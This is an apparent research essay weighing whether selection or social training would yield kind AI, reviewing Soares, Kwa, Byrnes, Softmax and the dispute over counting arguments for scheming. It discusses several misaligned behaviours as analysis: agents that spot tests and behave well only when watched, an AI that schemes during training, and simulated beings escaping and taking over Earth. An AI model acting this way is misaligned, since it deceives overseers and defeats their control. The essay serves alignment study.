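People who expect similar pressures to produce kind machines think that living among others who can help, refuse or retaliate is a problem with few good solutions, and that caring about others is one of the best. They therefore do not think human kindness was a fluke of primate history.

Few people defend this view in full. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares tentatively attributes it to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and advocates of shard theory, which holds that a person's values form during life as rewards strengthen different tendencies in different situations. Replies to the post suggest that some of them believe something weaker. Someone who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory called repeating the selection pressures "a doomed plan" and looked instead to how people learn. Wentworth thought many kinds of mind might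 independently arrive at the concepts of niceness and cooperation, but he was not very confident, and he agreed that the concepts might be specific to a world of mostly human minds. The strongest case for the view therefore combines arguments from people who would not all accept its conclusion.

### Why sociopaths stayed rare

About one adult in a hundred meets strict clinical criteria for psychopathy, a lack of empathy and guilt. Twin studies attribute roughly half of the variation in such traits to genes, so selection could have made them more or less common. If concern for others were only a disadvantage, people without it would have left more children and would by now be the majority.

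Even a small reproductive advantage would have been enough for indifference to others to spread. Suppose 1% of people carried a variant that removed their concern for others and gave them 1% more children than everyone else. In a simple model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, and carriers become the majority after about 460 generations. That is roughly 12,000 years, a small fraction of the few hundred thousand years our species has existed. Soares argues that no simple tweak to human psychology would make people much more successful at reproducing. This particular tweak might fail because, as Frank argues in his account of commitment, people avoid partners who seem not to care about them.

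This is good evidence that caring has benefited most people in human societies, but weaker evidence that it beats every alternative. A stable 1% would also fit the lasting mixture of honest people and opportunists that Frank expected. Caring people also competed only with the uncaring people that human mutations produced. Many psychopaths are impulsive and plan badly, which would hurt them even if nobody could read their motives. An artificial agent might lack concern for others and still be patient and careful.

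### Friendship in several lineages

Eyes have evolved independently at least fifty times. An octopus's eye closely resembles a human one, although the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses could barely tell light from dark. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages reach the same solution. In such cases, the problem seems to shape the result more than the starting point does.

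Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reasoning to social life. They cite "compelling evidence" that love, friendship and grief evolved separately in elephants, dolphins, whales and humans, as solutions to the problems that arise when members of a species meet often. They argue that researchers who want artificial agents to develop such abilities should expose them to the same problems. If they are right about the animals, humans are not the only run of the outer process we can learn from. The runs were not fully independent, though, because all these animals are mammals, whose mothers already nursed and guarded their young.

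Abrantes and colleagues propose a trial-and-error approach. Researchers would put simplified animals in a simplified environment, evolve them, and compare their behaviour with that of real animals. Where the two differed, the researchers would guess at the cause, such as a body, brain or reward system that was too simple, and try again.

Simulating evolution and learning together takes a great deal of computing power, so Abrantes and colleagues developed a method that uses learning in place of evolution. Their simulation rewards each agent directly for the survival and reproduction of its genes, including the copies its relatives carry, so an agent has a stake in each relative in proportion to the genes they share. But the hopeful argument depends on a step that this method skips, in which evolution produces drives such as sympathy. Those drives can move people to help even when none of their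 genes are at stake, whereas the simulation rewards an agent for helping a stranger only if its own genes benefit somehow. The researchers were trying to produce human-like intelligence and measured how well agents survived and reproduced, so they did not test whether such agents would be kind to humans.

### What children and designers add

Supporters also point out that children consistently grow up to care about others, even when they perceive the world very differently. People born blind never see a smile or a tearful face, yet nobody supposes they care less about others. If caring depended on finely tuned experiences, it should fail far more often than it does. But nearly all children start with much the same innate drives, so we can't infer from them how often an outer-loop search would find suitable drives.

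Supporters can argue that designers could select for kindness directly, whereas natural selection favored leaving descendants and produced kindness as a side effect. Designers could also control which agents meet, how often, and what each knows about the others. They could build a world in which a powerful agent survives only by helping slower and weaker ones, a condition human ancestors never faced.

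Designers have to use this control with some care. If everyone's reputation is known and cheating never pays, Bob, who respects others only when it benefits him, would never cheat. He would do just as well as Ann, who really cares about others, so selection would not favour her over him. To favour Ann, designers would have to stage opportunities to cheat that looked safe but weren't, and a clever enough Bob might learn to suspect that every opportunity was staged.

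### Morality as a set of solutions

A broader argument for the position starts from morality as cooperation, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's theory that moral rules are solutions to the recurring problems of living together. In 2019, Curry and colleagues reported on ethnographic records from sixty societies. The recorded moral judgements of certain kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly, were almost always favourable.

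Some people who work on alignment extend the theory to artificial agents. Agents that need one another would face many of the same problems as humans, so they should arrive at many of the same rules. They might even work out some of the rules by reasoning, for example by applying Kant's test of whether an agent could want everyone to act as it does. Defection fails because a group in which everyone defects is worse off than one in which everyone cooperates. Researchers could also experiment with simple agents, find out where their moral systems fail, and improve those systems well before agents were intelligent enough to be dangerous.

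The theory makes it more plausible that artificial societies would have rules against cheating and violence among their members. It is less clear whether those rules would be kind, since Curry's team found that people also praise bravery in conflict and deference to superiors. An agent can also follow Kant's reasoning without caring about its conclusion, and the conclusion depends on who counts as "everyone".

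### Kwa's plan to rerun human evolution

In *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, Thomas Kwa (2022) works out what it would mean to act on the hopeful view. He addresses people who think that alignment will probably fail but that human evolution would still have produced something like human values if it had gone somewhat differently. He reports that some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guess that an AI with the values of elephants, or of aliens who evolved much as humans did, might be about half as good as one with human values. By human values he means what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

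Kwa accepts that a list of human values may be fragile. An AI that pursued everything people care about except novelty might fill the future with repetitions of a single ideal experience. But he suggests that the process that produced those values may be sturdier. He thinks it quite possible that reproducing fewer than a hundred features of human evolution would be enough to get half the value. Candidates include romantic love and the ability to learn what others think by asking them.

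Researchers would first identify these features, then design a series of training environments that reproduced the evolution of social beings, keeping as many of the features as their resources allowed. If alignment still looked hopeless, they would run the process. As the simulated beings approached human ability, the researchers would modify them or breed them selectively to bring their values closer to ours. The beings would then become superintelligent, break out of the simulation and take over the Earth before anyone built a worse AI.

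In the last few generations, breeders would favour agents that were inclined to cooperate with alien species, cared about a wide range of beings, and were cautious about building powerful AI. Kwa thinks this selection could, in an optimistic case, be as strong as the selection that turned wolves into dogs, which he puts at thousands of bits. Each bit halves the range of possibilities, so ten bits would pick out about one agent in a thousand. The breeding could therefore work even if suitable agents were rare at the start, as long as the breeders could recognise them. Kwa thinks deception is probably not a huge concern if the breeding is brief and ends before the agents surpass humans. This seems too hopeful, because people of ordinary intelligence already behave better in front of anyone who decides their future.

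Kwa names six conditions that the plan must meet.

| Condition | Kwa's assessment |
|---|---|
| Humanlike aliens have values at least about half as good as ours | Plausible, but false if our values depend on many accidents that nobody can identify |
| The plan is easier than solving alignment | Unknown |
| Training reproduces the aliens' values well enough | Depends on how many features researchers can afford to keep |
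| Training is not much more expensive than for other AI | Probably false |
| The simulated beings do not build a dangerous AI of their own | Probably true before they become superintelligent, since humans could warn them and stop the simulation |
| The work does not give humans dangerous new capabilities | The risk seems large |

If each of the six conditions had a 75% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 18%. Kwa does not estimate the conditions separately, but he puts the chance that the plan is a good idea below 20%.

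The hardest trade-off is between saving computing power and preserving the conditions that made humans kind. A simulation could skip much of what makes natural evolution slow, such as the twenty years a human takes to grow up, perhaps by copying memories into newborn agents. Kwa thinks developers might agree to use three times as much computing power as a rival method needs, but perhaps not a thousand times. But every shortcut may remove something that helped produce kindness. One commenter lists the likely substitutions, including a video game in place of the ancestral environment, and concludes that the plan would amount to training a network "to do things that seem nice, and hoping for the best". The same commenter thinks that evolution restarted from chimpanzees might well lead to values fairly similar to ours, but that evolution restarted from the first self-copying molecules probably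 would not.

Another commenter objects that Kwa's standard for success is very low, roughly an AI no worse than a hot-tempered psychopath raised on an alien planet. Other methods might meet that standard more easily. The simulated beings might also build dangerous AI after escaping, or remove their own social instincts if competition rewarded it. Even if the plan worked, it would end with a takeover by beings whose values are only partly like ours, so the result might not be a benign agent.

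A more optimistic reader thinks Kwa asks for too much, because basic cooperative values need far less than a rerun of evolution and emerge when agents repeatedly play games in which all sides can gain. The reader makes an exception for respect for weaker beings, who have little to offer in return, and suggests producing it by assigning each agent at random to be a human or an animal in every round. If the stronger player can gain 2 by making the weaker lose 6, a design that meets only copies of itself and spends half its time in each role would lose an average of 2 per round if it always exploited the weaker player. An outer-loop search would therefore favour designs that held back. But an agent facing others whose behaviour it couldn't affect would still gain by exploiting them whenever it was the stronger. And an AI that had left the game for good would no longer have to expect a turn as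 the animal.

### Social games as a route to intelligence

Some research that seems to support the hopeful position has a different purpose. Google DeepMind's work on social intelligence includes Melting Pot, a collection of games that tests how well trained agents deal with unfamiliar partners. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of whom work at DeepMind, make the general case for this kind of research as a way to develop intelligence. They argue that an agent learning alone in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions and stops learning. Other learning agents keep changing the world around it, so it always has something new to learn. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, come closer to kindness, but their aim is to explain how self-interested individuals come to cooperate.

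Other people treat such games as a possible route to safe AI. The optimistic reader of Kwa's post, for example, expects progress in eliciting cooperation in the games to show how useful the approach would be for alignment. That is a reasonable use of the games, but they would mainly provide evidence about behaviour. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also give some reason for caution. In their theory, social life can reward agents for predicting and controlling others while becoming harder to predict themselves. They add that existing methods for getting artificial agents to cooperate tend to be brittle and to work poorly in new situations.

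### Organic alignment

Softmax, a San Francisco start-up founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, pursues such games as a route to alignment. Its *Scaling alignment* describes "organic alignment", in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of the group's flourishing, as the cells of a body do. The company plans to train agents to align in small groups. Each successful group would then act as a larger agent and learn to align with other groups, and so on until the agents could align with humans.

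An early version of the idea came from kin selection. In *Metta Learning*, Bloomin proposes that agents share rewards, hoping this will lead to both general intelligence and cooperation. In the game that the open-source project Metta AI built to test this, agents gather diamonds, turn them into energy and use the energy to earn rewards. They can also give energy away, or attack others and steal from them. Kinship scores between agents range from close relative to stranger. If one agent received half of another's rewards, it would gain by giving up 1 to provide the other with 3, just as Hamilton's rule predicts for full siblings. But the designers wrote the agents' stake in each other into the reward function, so cooperation between close kin would not show that selection can produce such a stake.

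In an exchange in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear claims that once agents are in a "shared attractor basin", becoming smarter helps them stay aligned. He expects failures to look like cancer, with single agents growing at the expense of the rest, and says the group will need something like an immune system. A commenter doubts that an immune system would help if attack were much easier than defence.

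The comparison with bodies is less encouraging than it looks. A body's cells carry nearly identical genes, so their interests hardly conflict, and the body removes many of the cells that misbehave. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that when individuals merge into a larger whole, the parts tend to become simpler over time, and so easier to control. In a whole made up of humans and advanced AI, humans would be the simpler parts. A critic in *Alignment first, intelligence later* worries that the AIs might come to see humans as parasites. A reply there explaining Softmax's view concedes that the method cannot produce an AI that follows a fixed specification, but argues that only an AI that "has agency and chooses to care about us" is stable.

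Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes how, by November 2026, the company was running leagues of multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents competed for rank. Softmax's stated mission was still organic alignment. But leagues reward winning, so cooperation helps an agent only in games where it leads to winning.

### Getting into the right region

In a weaker version of the position, social pressures need only produce agents that are roughly kind, and developers can then test them, discard the bad ones and improve the rest. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* describes a similar cycle of testing and improvement in sealed simulations, although it starts from the brain's mechanisms for empathy and love. The agents might even help. The shard theory reviewer suggests that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, would try to avoid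 changes to itself that would destroy that value. The reviewer adds that instilling a value this firmly is probably difficult.

How much testing can achieve depends on what other agents selection produces. Suppose that 20 runs in a hundred produce benign agents, and that all of these pass a given test, along with a quarter of the others. After one test, 20 benign agents and 20 others remain. After three independent tests, only about one of the others is left. But if 40 of the 80 others recognise tests and always behave well in them, those 40 will pass any number of tests, and an agent that has passed them all will have at most a one-in-three chance of being benign. Breeding from the survivors would not help, because it would copy the imitators along with the benign agents.

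So the weaker version can succeed even if kind agents are fairly uncommon, as long as convincing imitators are much rarer. Frank's argument gives some reason to expect this among humans, who find it hard to fake concern for a lifetime without a slip. It gives less reason to expect this among artificial agents if they can fake concern easily.

### What the position has to assume

Both versions work only if selection acts on motives, so other agents or the designers must be able to tell which agents really care. The rarity of sociopathy suggests that humans can tell this about one another, but they have had a very long time to become good at it.

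The argument also requires kindness to be a common solution for minds that are not built like ours. If elephants and whales did evolve friendship separately, that would be some evidence for this, but their brains are far more like human brains than a neural network is. Developers would then have to know which pressures mattered and be able to reproduce them with the resources they were willing to spend, which Kwa doubts.

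Finally, the agents' concern must last after they no longer need anyone's help, and it must extend to humans. That probably requires humans, or something very like them, to take part in the agents' social world.

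## The case that selection has too many possible endpoints

Kind human ancestors had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances and win trust. Soares accepts this in *Niceness is unnatural*, but he doubts that selection for the same results would lead to kindness again. The core of this outcome-space argument is that selection rewarded the alliances, which he thinks many kinds of mind could have formed.

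Soares argues that an agent can do what kindness did for our ancestors without being kind. He also argues that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently, and that empathy seems to depend on quirks of the human brain. He adds that even an AI that acquired some kindness might discard it on reflection.

### Other ways to win trust

Soares describes kindness as partly adopting the values of others. Someone who wants what her partner wants has little reason to betray him. But an agent could also win trust by building a history of honest dealing, having a mind that others can read, or merging with its allies.

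An agent with a history of honesty may keep its promises only because its record is valuable. Suppose it expects ten more partnerships, each worth 4, and a single exposed betrayal would end them all. Its record is then worth 40, so if exposure is certain, it will refuse any smaller bribe. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, a bribe of more than 4 is enough. This agent is much like Bob, who respects others only when it benefits him, and Frank answers that people tend to see through Bob. So this kind of honesty can replace real concern only where betrayals are nearly always exposed. That might be the case for software agents that keep complete records of their dealings.

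In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs can cooperate in a single round of a social dilemma if each can read the other's code before it moves. Suppose a program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it will cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. The programs need no feelings about each other. Frank's argument for sincere concern assumes that people have to infer motives from small signs. If partners can check directly what an agent will do, Ann's conscience gives her no advantage over someone who cares about nobody but is bound to keep the deal.

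Two agents with different goals could merge by building a single successor that pursues both goals in agreed proportions. Neither would then have a partner to betray. The closest people come to this is pooling their money in a marriage or a company, but two programs might be able to do it.

Human ancestors couldn't open their minds to inspection or merge them, so the rarity of sociopaths is weak evidence about how caring would compare with these two alternatives. None of Soares's three alternatives to caring protects anyone whose trust the agent doesn't need. For example, if two merged agents wanted to build a bridge, they would have no reason to spare a village in the way.

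Showing that alternatives exist is easier than showing that selection would favour them. Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, tested an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers what other players want and believe from how they act. In an evolutionary competition, it beat existing strategies that follow fixed rules, like tit-for-tat, and sustained cooperation across a wider range of environments and error rates. The agent gives weight to other players' payoffs, but only as far as it believes that they do the same. The winner therefore adopted some of its partners' goals, which mildly supports the hopeful view, but it would stop doing so for anyone it took to be a defector. The competition also doesn't show how often a blind search would find such a strategy, because researchers designed this one.

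### The settings inside kindness

Even if selection favours minds that adopt some of their partners' goals, Soares points out that they could do so in many ways. They might adopt a few of those goals or nearly all of them, and their patience might last a day or a lifetime. They would also need some defence against fakers and bullies, some sense of which kinds of cheating matter, and some boundary between tolerating others and befriending them. Humans have one particular combination of these traits, and Soares thinks other combinations could work as well.

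In models of reciprocity, quite different rules can sustain cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat often forgives a defection, while the stern rule that Pacheco and colleagues studied penalises anyone who helps a known cheat. A population that followed the stern rule might let anyone with a bad reputation starve.

Soares thinks we should expect selection to have many possible endpoints. Selection rewarded having children, and kindness helped only indirectly, through alliances and trust. It would be surprising if only one such indirect route existed, or if the route did not depend on circumstances. His example is that power corrupts people. An AI might have a similar weakness with a different trigger. People know roughly which situations make others cruel or dishonest and have built safeguards such as audits and elections, but they would have no safeguard against a trigger they had never seen.

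He also refers to *Three Worlds Collide*, a science fiction story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works. In the story, humans meet an alien species whose members eat most of their own children. The aliens' ancestors had far more young than their groups could feed, so a parent who spared her own was cheating everyone else. Eating one's children became central to their morality. The example illustrates how a fair solution to a social dilemma could horrify outsiders, though a story is not evidence that such a species is likely.

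But developers need only a benign agent, not an exact copy of human kindness, and many settings don't affect whether an agent is benign. An agent could lose patience sooner than a human and still be benign if it responded by walking away. Other settings matter a great deal, such as whose goals the agent adopts and what it does to those it regards as cheats. Some benign agents would not be kind at all. The benign share of possible minds is therefore larger than the share with humanlike kindness, though we can't tell from Soares's examples how much larger.

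### Empathy and the machinery for oneself

Soares finds it plausible that people model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. This would be an efficient shortcut, because human brains are similar. It would also explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt, since the brain would represent both people's feelings in a compatible format. An AI might have nothing that corresponds exactly to pain, and the functions that pain serves in us might be split among several parts of it. Its model of a human might then have little in common with its model of itself, and training that would teach a child empathy might not teach the AI empathy. Soares offers this as one example of how differently built minds can respond differently to the same incentives.

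Yudkowsky and Soares tell a fuller version of the story in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Early humans needed to predict who would be a friend and who would betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but early humans had brains similar to one another's, so they evolved the ability to imagine being someone else and notice what they would think in that person's place. Doing this also affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a decent guess and expect the real history to be more complicated.

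They argue that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can't take the same shortcut. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections a little at a time to improve its score, and it doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it could reuse to model humans. An AI can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, because it has no toes and no pain signals.

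Some evidence supports the human half of this account. Tania Singer and colleagues reported in 2004 that parts of the brain that respond to a person's own pain also respond when her partner is in pain. But shared experience may matter less than this account implies. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found in 2006 that people born unable to feel pain judged other people's pain from their faces about as well as anyone else. These people could still draw on the rest of human emotional life, which an AI might lack.

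A search among artificial agents could produce the shortcut too, since each agent's neighbours would have minds like its own. The shard theory reviewer expects AI developers to make some similar design choices anyway, partly because machine learning tends to exploit easy shortcuts. But the agents would then empathise with one another, and humans would still be strange to them. An AI trained on human writing has to model people closely, but it can predict their pain without minding it, as a skilled torturer does.

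### Aliens and robot arms

*Human Values Are Contingent* extends the argument beyond empathy. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution gave our ancestors feelings for allies, mates and relatives because they needed these relationships before they were clever enough to manage them by explicit reasoning. Those feelings then blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who became good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups might have evolved exact kinship instincts that distinguished a relative who shared 50 percent of their inheritance from one who shared 12.5 percent, and might have formed other alliances only by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares add that insect-like aliens might not need a general sense of fellowship either.

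Culture adds more historical accidents, which would make it harder for an engineer to get the same result every time. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all people equal played a part in ending most slavery, and they aren't sure that humanity would have come to value everyone equally without it. They add that people with much the same biology still end up with very different values.

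Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened, but not shocked, to find that only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings like us. This figure does not come from data. They still think such concern is much more likely to arise in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

They compare expecting machines to be kind with expecting a robot arm to need soft skin and blood after seeing only living arms. Living arms have blood because of what evolution could easily build, and robot arms use metal and electricity instead. The analogy shows that a machine can do a living thing's work by very different means. But most robot arms have joints, because anything that has to reach in several directions must bend somehow. Soares and his opponents disagree about whether concern for others is more like blood or more like joints, and the analogy can't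 settle that.

### Byrnes on evolving social instincts

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of possible future AI that learns the way the brain does. He considers a proposal to run an outer-loop search in a world where artificial agents have to cooperate, in the hope that altruism would emerge. He suspects that a similar hope motivated DeepMind's Melting Pot games. In presenting the games, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) do say that research on many interacting agents promises technology that is "more human-like and more human-compatible".

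Byrnes first objects that social life produces very different instincts in different animals. Humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and wolves are all intensely social, but chimpanzees and wolves show far more reactive aggression than humans and bonobos. These differences can evolve quickly. Olive and hamadryas baboons separated about 300,000 years ago, yet hamadryas females readily let males herd them while olive females strongly resist. Byrnes thinks the outcome is sensitive to who has power over whom, and that the same conditions may lead to any of several stable results. Designers would find it hard to steer such a process by adjusting a virtual world.

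Byrnes's second objection is that the agents would evolve instincts for dealing with one another, whereas people need them to be kind to humans. Jacob Cannell, who proposed raising agents in sealed simulations, doubted that this would be a problem. He thought an agent would need a strangely specific detector to tell simulated people from real ones, and would have to be confident that it was no longer in a simulation. Byrnes replied that the brain recognises people through rough, overlapping cues, such as faces, voices, smells and touch, which leave a lot undecided. For example, people treat some animals almost as family and run factory farms for others. Byrnes therefore thinks nobody can say in advance whether evolved agents would treat humans as friends, as outsiders, or as things to which social feelings don't apply. Cannell's answer is stronger for agents that grow up among realistic simulated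 humans than for agents that meet only one another.

Byrnes also points out that human instincts are not a safe target. Evolution gave people jealousy, spite and bloodlust along with sympathy, so even a search that perfectly reproduced human nature would reproduce those traits. He supported his case with an evolutionary claim about sociopathy until January 2026, when he withdrew it because he no longer believed it.

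People would also understand the product of a blind search less well than a design they had written themselves. Engineers who write a reward function know what it rewards, even if they can't read everything the agent learns from it. But if a search builds the whole agent from scratch, they may not even be able to find the part that assigns rewards. This makes it harder to pick out the good runs when only some succeed.

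### From a count to a probability

These arguments all suggest that selection could have many endpoints. How reliable selection is also depends on how likely each endpoint is.

Let *S* be the set of designs in the search space that satisfy the selection pressure. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability that the search ends at a particular design *d* in *S*, so that these probabilities add up to 1. Let *b*(*d*) be 1 if that design is benign and 0 if it isn't. The reliability of the search is then

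*R* = the sum of *p*(*d*) × *b*(*d*) over every design in *S*

*R* is the share of successful designs that are benign, with each design weighted by the chance that the search will reach it. If the search is equally likely to reach every successful design, *R* equals the unweighted proportion that are benign. Otherwise the two can differ greatly, as in these examples with a thousand successful designs.

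| Benign designs out of 1,000 | Chance of reaching each benign design, compared with each of the others | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The same | 1% |
| 10 | 100 times as high | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 times as high | 91% |
| 900 | One fiftieth as high | 15% |

Someone arguing from a raw count of possible endpoints would be pessimistic about the first three cases and optimistic about the last, and would be right only about the first case.

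In biology, selection can act only on the variants that arise, and some arise far more often than others. Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and colleagues argued in 2022 that evolution tends to produce simple and symmetrical structures because many more genetic sequences code for them. RNA molecules, for example, could fold into a vast number of shapes, but those in nature mostly take the small fraction of shapes that random mutation produces most often.

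Kindness may have had a similar advantage in human evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* suggests that our ancestors could have evolved a fairly undiscriminating concern for others because it was simpler and less demanding than a selective one, provided they seldom had the chance to waste help on outsiders. Suppose someone helps a hundred times, and three of those acts go to outsiders who will never return the favour. If each wasted act sets her back 1 unit, a mechanism for screening out outsiders would save her 3. But if it also led her to mistake five allies for outsiders, and each mistake set her back 2 units, she would be 7 units worse off than if she had helped everyone. With thirty outsiders instead of three, the same mechanism would leave her 20 units better off.

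Selection may be less likely to produce kindness in machines than it was in humans. An agent that can easily remember every partner and calculate what each is worth gains less from following a simple, generous rule. It may also have alternatives that human ancestors lacked, such as letting others read its mind. But designers can change which outcomes are likely by choosing where the search starts, which designs it tries and whom the agents meet.

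Weighting can't help if *S* contains no benign designs, an objection Byrnes added in February 2026. A search varies a limited number of features, and he thinks every combination of them could easily lead to a callous AI that tries to kill people. Similarly, for the thirsty agents that Singh and colleagues studied, a search that varied only the rewards for hunger could never have found the best reward function.

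Byrnes worries about this because most reward functions score what an agent visibly does. Developers who want to punish an AI for lying can then punish it only when it gets caught, which may teach it to lie more skilfully. He therefore thinks a safe agent needs a very unusual reward function. If he is right, researchers would have to work out what a safe design looks like before they could be confident that their search included one.

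### Ten details

A simple calculation seems to support Soares's point about the details of kindness. Suppose a benign agent needs ten of them, such as whose goals it adopts and how it treats cheats, to be close enough to the human version. If each has an independent 0.8 chance of being close enough, the chance that all ten are is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Nearly nine runs in ten would therefore fail, even though each detail is likely to turn out well.

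The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. In every case below, each detail still has a 0.8 chance of landing close enough.

| How the ten details are related | Chance of a benign agent |
|---|---|
| Independent, and all ten are necessary | 0.11 |
| Half of all runs give each detail a 0.98 chance and the other half give each a 0.62 chance, and all ten are necessary | 0.41 |
| Two groups of five, each of which succeeds or fails as a whole | 0.64 |
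| Independent, but any eight are enough | 0.68 |
| All ten succeed or fail together | 0.80 |

The details are plausibly correlated if they share a cause. An agent that adopts its partners' goals because it models them as it models itself might get patience, forgiveness and a dislike of cruelty from the same mechanism. In that case, a run that got the mechanism right would get many details right at once. Details can also work against each other. Greater patience may leave an agent more open to exploitation, which would favour harsher treatment of suspected cheats. If improving one detail often made another worse, the chance of getting all ten right could be lower than 0.11.

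These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody knows how many details matter, how close is close enough, or how strongly the details are correlated. A commenter on Soares's post similarly objected that his argument depends on how sensitive the outcome is to details, and that he should have defended high sensitivity directly. Soares shows that human kindness is full of detail, but a process can have many details, most of which have little effect on the outcome.

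### The dispute over counting arguments

The best-known criticism of this style of reasoning is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2024 paper *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It responds to an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to that argument, an enormous range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well sincerely, so training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

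Belrose and Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Suppose a network must learn the right yes or no answer for each of 1,024 possible inputs, and it trains on 900 of them. There are 2^124 ways to answer the rest, and only one is entirely right. By that reasoning, the network should do no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Yet trained networks often do well on new inputs, because training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the data. Belrose and Pope concluded that a count of possible goals is no evidence about which goals training will produce.

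Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that they were counting the wrong things. Training searches over the settings of a network's connections, and many more of these settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. A count of settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will often generalise well. Hubinger thought such a count might still favour scheming. The dispute then becomes about which kinds of mind the most settings produce.

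Belrose and Pope were criticising a 2023 report on scheming by Joe Carlsmith, who had also described a looser version of the argument. It holds that if training could produce a schemer in many ways, and nobody knows which outcome training favours, people should take the possibility of scheming seriously. It assumes only that people need a reason to be confident of avoiding scheming, not that all outcomes are equally likely.

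Belrose and Pope's criticism applies to the outcome-space argument wherever that argument relies only on the number of possible outcomes. An unkind outcome isn't necessarily likely just because there are "lots of ways" to serve the function of kindness. But Soares also gives reasons that bear on how likely each outcome is. He argues that an AI would lack the shortcut behind human empathy and could use methods that weren't available to human ancestors. Counting endpoints can't confirm or refute those reasons. People would have to test them by finding out what searches produce.

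Uncertainty about the weights also affects the two sides differently. Anyone who claims that selection would almost never produce a benign agent needs evidence that *R* is low, while anyone who proposes to rely on selection needs evidence that *R* is high, and showing that the pessimist has miscounted doesn't provide it. The outcome-space argument is therefore still a valid objection to relying on selection, despite Belrose and Pope's criticism, although it falls well short of proving that kind machines would be rare.

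### Contingent but not unnatural

Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, suggested that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural" in Soares's title, because niceness appears often and reliably in nature. This is a fair correction, and if niceness arises repeatedly from different starting points, that is also evidence that selection has a considerable chance of producing it. It would be weaker evidence about machines if the starting points were all mammals, as with elephants and whales.

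Turner does not conclude that developers should imitate evolution. In a separate discussion of the origins of human values, he agreed that most runs of evolution would not produce them. He is more interested in how a person's values form during life, a process he thinks is less fragile. He imagines a woman and an alternate version of her who grew up with two innate rewards swapped, so that scuttling spiders delight the alternate as small fluffy animals delight other people. The two could still get along. The original could fill part of the galaxy with rabbits and leave another part for the alternate's spiders.

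Turner's example supports the view that only some details of human values are necessary to avoid disaster. After the swap, the two versions have different tastes in animals, but they can strike a bargain because each still respects what the other wants. If the swap had affected this respect instead, the second version might have taken the whole galaxy. The example doesn't show how likely a search is to get the necessary details right.

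The shard theory reviewer, who called repeating the selection pressures a doomed plan, still thinks niceness has some basin of attraction. The accidents of our ancestral environment affect people today only through the minds they produced, so someone who understood those minds could ignore the accidents and reproduce the result without slow neurons or DNA. The reviewer is not trying to recreate everyday human niceness, and thinks one of the hard parts of the problem is getting an AI to care about other agents at all for their own sake.

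Part of this disagreement comes from two different properties of a basin. An agent that already cares about others, and approves of caring, may resist changes that would make it stop caring, so the basin could be hard to leave. But *R* depends on how often a search enters the basin, and a basin that is hard to leave can still be very small. The reviewer proposes skipping the search and directly building the machinery behind human social instincts.

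## The case for copying the mechanism instead of the selection

Billions of infants, in very different families and cultures, have grown into adults who care about at least some other people. Researchers can study how this development works today, whatever pressures gave rise to it. People who want to copy the mechanisms of kindness therefore see no need to repeat the selection that produced them.

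One supporter compared copying the mechanism to inventing the aeroplane, noting that the Wright brothers studied birds and did not have to evolve them again. History only partly supports the comparison. According to Smithsonian Magazine (2020), gliding birds inspired inventors to build fixed wings curved to create lift, and the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation in 1889. But the magazine adds that watching birds may also have delayed progress, because bird flight was far too intricate to copy at the time. Wilbur Wright credited birds with ideas about how to control an aircraft, but some forty years after the first flight, Orville denied that the brothers had learned anything useful from birds.

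Successful aircraft inventors copied the curved wing of birds and left out the flapping. To copy kindness in the same way, researchers would have to know which parts of human psychology produce it. Faults would also be harder to detect than they were in early aircraft. A bad glider falls out of the sky, whereas an AI with a faulty version of kindness might behave well until it had a reason not to.

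### What designers would gain

Designers who write the reward function can read it, adjust it and leave parts out, which may be impossible with one found by an outer-loop search. Byrnes, who has developed this position in the most detail, thinks that human social instincts are at least partly modular. If he is right, designers could turn down the circuit behind spite, perhaps to zero, and turn up the one behind compassion, perhaps beyond the human range. He expects side effects and suspects that some kind and unkind drives may be impossible to separate.

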